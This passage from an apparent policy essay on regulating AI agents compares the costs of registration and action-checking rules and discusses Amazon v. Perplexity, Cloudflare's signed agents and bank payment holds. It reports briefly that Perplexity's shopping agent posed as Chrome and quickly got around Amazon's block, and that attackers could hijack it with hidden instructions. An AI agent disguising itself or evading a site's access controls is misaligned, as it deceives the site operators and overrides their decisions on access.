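If registration costs *F* a year and checking an act costs *a* on average, the identity rule and the action rule cost the same at *n* = *F*/*a* acts a year. Here that is 3,000/0.003, or one million acts. The action rule is cheaper only below that number. The hobbyist would pay 500 times as much under the identity rule as under the action rule, and would probably give up the agent.

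The firm loses its advantage if it has to register fifty agents separately, because each performs only 200,000 acts. Costs therefore depend heavily on whether the law registers agents or providers. A provider with 10,000 customers could recover the $3,000 by charging each of them 30 cents. The hobbyist has no customers to share the cost with, and Senator Warner's draft counts people who run their own agents as providers.

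False alarms add much more to the cost of checking than computing does. At the median speed in Fatmi's tests, one workstation would complete ten million checks in just over six hours. But if the gatekeeper held one act in a hundred, the average cost would rise to 2.1 cents, the firm's bill would reach $210,000, and the break-even point would fall to about 143,000 acts.

Gatekeepers such as banks also have fixed costs. A checking system that costs $1 million a year adds 0.1 cents to each payment at a bank that handles a billion payments a year, and 20 cents at one that handles five million. Action rules can therefore favour large banks, just as registration favours large firms. Compliance with money-laundering rules already takes a larger share of expenses at small banks than at large ones. A small bank can narrow the gap by renting software from a vendor.

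Identity systems can also be expensive per act if they record everything an agent does. In 2016 the SEC estimated that the Consolidated Audit Trail would cost the industry about $2.4 billion to set up and $1.7 billion a year to run, though it would replace some older reporting systems.

Regulators can exempt small users from registration by setting a threshold, as India does for investors who write their own algorithms and as the CFTC tried to do in its second version of Regulation AT. For example, they could require registration only from users whose agents take more than 100,000 actions a year, which would exempt hobbyists but not large firms.

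### What licences have done to market entry

The best evidence on how licensing affects entry comes from existing occupational licences for people. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, compared neighbouring areas across US state borders where licensing laws differed. Licensing reduced the number of people in an occupation by an average of 17% to 27%. Many of those licences require months of training, so the result is a better guide to the occupational licences that Hadfield and Koh imagine for agents in law or finance than to a register that requires only a name and address.

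In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues studied an online platform for home repairs. Customers cared much more about prices and reviews than about whether the platform had verified a worker's licence. Stricter licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with greater customer satisfaction. A café owner choosing an AI agent might similarly ignore its registration badge. The finding on satisfaction is harder to apply to agents, because a customer can tell whether a tap still drips but not whether an agent would obey a hidden instruction in an email.

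New York introduced a licence for cryptocurrency businesses in 2015, and at least ten companies announced they would leave the state. The application fee was $5,000, but the exchange Bitstamp put its total cost at about $100,000. These were software firms that could easily serve customers elsewhere, as many agent providers can. The departures don't show whether New Yorkers lost good services or dangerous ones.

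A plain identity check is much less burdensome. In 2016 FinCEN estimated that identifying the people behind a company would add 20 to 40 minutes to opening a bank account. The wholesaler could accept that delay once, but nobody could repeat the check for every copy of an agent when each copy lasts for one phone call.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), the most relevant study of small software developers, covers 4.1 million apps in Google's store. It attributes the exit of about a third of the apps to the EU's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, and finds that the number of new apps fell by half. The law mostly regulates what developers do with personal data, so it is closer to an action rule than to a register. But developers still have to learn the rules and set up procedures before the first user arrives, and the hobbyist's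 bill stays at $6 only if a gatekeeper does that work instead.

### Amazon and Perplexity

A developer that identifies its agent can also lose access to customers. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) wrote that Amazon had found Comet's agent in its store in August 2025, presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

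Browsers send websites a line of text, called a user-agent string, that identifies the browser. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block Perplexity's assistant.

Amazon argues that companies whose software buys things for customers should operate openly and respect a shop's decision on whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Kaba added that Amazon needs to know which visitors are agents to manage security risks, and pointed to reports that attackers could hijack Comet with hidden instructions. Comet might also miss the best price or the option to add an item to an existing delivery.

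Perplexity answers that "user agents are exactly that: agents of the user", quoted in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*. It told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). Amazon does have a commercial interest in the dispute. It had presented its own shopping agent in April 2025, and sellers pay it to put their products high in the search results, where an outside agent can skip those products.

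It is not unusual for one browser to disguise itself as another. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that websites have long switched off features for browsers they don't recognise, so new browsers copy the user-agent strings of popular ones. Chrome's string still contains the names "Mozilla" and "Safari".

Amazon wanted Comet to identify itself and Perplexity to accept whatever Amazon then decided. As long as identifying an agent gets it blocked, its developer has a strong reason to hide the agent, and Amazon doesn't get the security information it says it needs. Amazon could handle part of the risk by checking purchases instead, for example by having customers confirm any order to a new address. This would work with any browser, but it wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from reading a customer's order history.

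Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its shopping assistant out of Amazon's store. The Ninth Circuit appeals court put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and overturned it on 4 August.

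The case depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The judges held that the assistant is a tool, not a person, and that the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers. They worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. The Knight First Amendment Institute had argued in a brief that this reading would also threaten tools that journalists and researchers run through volunteers' accounts.

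The court in effect chose the principal over the agent provider. This helps Perplexity but could move the legal risk to its users, since the opinion left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman warns that if more sites rely on such terms, people could accidentally incur serious liability unless they check their permission to use every site. A customer who asks an agent to compare forty shops is unlikely to read the terms of each one.

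The ruling is also narrow. Ropes & Gray caution that courts might treat an agent differently if it contacts a shop directly from its provider's servers. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against rogue agents (MLex, *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

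The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Shops can evidently still try to block agents by technical means, regardless of what the hacking law covers. Meta can afford a long dispute, but a two-person company whose customers mostly shop at Amazon probably can't.

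### Cloudflare's signed agents

A digital signature is much harder to fake than a user-agent string, which anyone can copy. Cloudflare, a network company that protects a large share of the world's websites, has proposed Web Bot Auth, a system in which agents sign their requests to websites. It also created a category of "signed agents", naming ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first outside members and adding its own browser product.

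Cloudflare chose these four because their customers use them as remote browsers. A remote browser contacts the shop from its provider's computers, so the Comet ruling may not protect the provider. That gives the provider more reason to seek websites' approval. In Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, a Block engineer says that the signatures let websites trust Goose, an open-source agent that people can run on their own machines.

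Critics think the system gives Cloudflare too much power. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts that signed requests are the right long-term approach but objects that the design makes Cloudflare both the arbiter and the way in. Tech Policy Press's *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* raises the possibility that a newcomer competing with one of Cloudflare's partners might end up on its list of AI bots to block, which the company updates on its own. This concern is hypothetical, but developers often can't appeal to a court when a company excludes them, as they usually can when a public licensing body does.

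Cloudflare replies in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that anyone can implement the standards and that it is "one option, not the whole stack". Cloudflare has also proposed a registry format, a list of addresses where websites can find agents' public keys. A university or trade group could publish its own list, and websites could choose which lists to trust. This answers the technical part of the objection, but the other lists won't help developers much if most websites keep whatever list their security company switches on by default.

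The developer of an open-source agent can't hide a shared private key in the program, because anyone could copy it. The hobbyist would therefore need a separate key and would have to persuade somebody to list it. The people who keep these lists may find it easier to ignore unknown developers than to check them. Banks have avoided some customers in a similar way. In a 2018 report on banks near the Mexican border, the Government Accountability Office estimated that 80% had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered a high money-laundering risk, because such customers brought closer supervision.

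### When an ID opens doors

Registration could also help small developers if it gave their agents a right to use platforms. An unregistered agent depends on each platform's willingness to admit it, and some companies fear that fewer human visitors will mean less advertising revenue. Warner's bill would require large platforms to admit registered agents on the same terms as users, and Davis Wright Tremaine note that a platform couldn't favour its own agents. A person could then have an outside agent buy things on Facebook Marketplace, an example from PYMNTS's *Bill to Regulate AI Agents Surfaces in US Senate*.

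A developer who charges $5 a month could cover a $3,000 registration with a year's fees from fifty customers. That is a modest price for access to every large platform, and probably much less than the cost of a lawsuit against one of them. But the tennis club's hobbyist has no customers to cover the fee. The bill would also limit the use of customers' data for advertising, which Davis Wright Tremaine expect to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees. Users could then end up paying for agents that would otherwise have been free.

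Some evidence from finance suggests that official recognition helps young companies. In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) studied a British scheme that lets selected financial technology firms test products under a regulator's supervision. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital afterwards, and their chance of raising any capital rose by 50%. But the regulator picks those firms and watches them closely. Investors and shops would learn much less from a register that accepted everyone, and a more selective register would be harder for small developers to enter.

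An ID is of little use to a small developer if its agent has no right to access websites. Perplexity's Comet browser could have identified itself to Amazon for free, but Amazon would then have blocked it.

### Delay and wrongful refusal

Action rules spare hobbyists the registration fee, but they delay honest users' transactions. A day's delay to an $80 refund is a nuisance, but other delays lose users money. If an agent finds a flight for $200 and the bank holds the payment for an hour, the fare might rise to $260. The customer then loses $60 and the bank loses nothing, whereas the bank may have to cover the loss if it lets a theft through. The bank will therefore hold too many payments.

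Britain has tried to correct this. Since October 2024, banks there have generally had to reimburse people tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The government then gave banks up to 72 extra hours to investigate a payment if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and cover any interest or late fees it causes. This gives banks some reason not to hold payments carelessly, but the customer with the flight would still lose $60.

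Banks are also likely to hold some agents' payments more often than others'. A bank has years of records on a popular agent and none on a hobbyist's, so it might hold one in twenty of the hobbyist's payments instead of one in a thousand. The hobbyist would then face about two holds a week, and the yearly cost would rise from $6 to $202. If a credential led the bank to treat the agent like any other, the hobbyist should be willing to pay up to $196 a year for it, but not $3,000.
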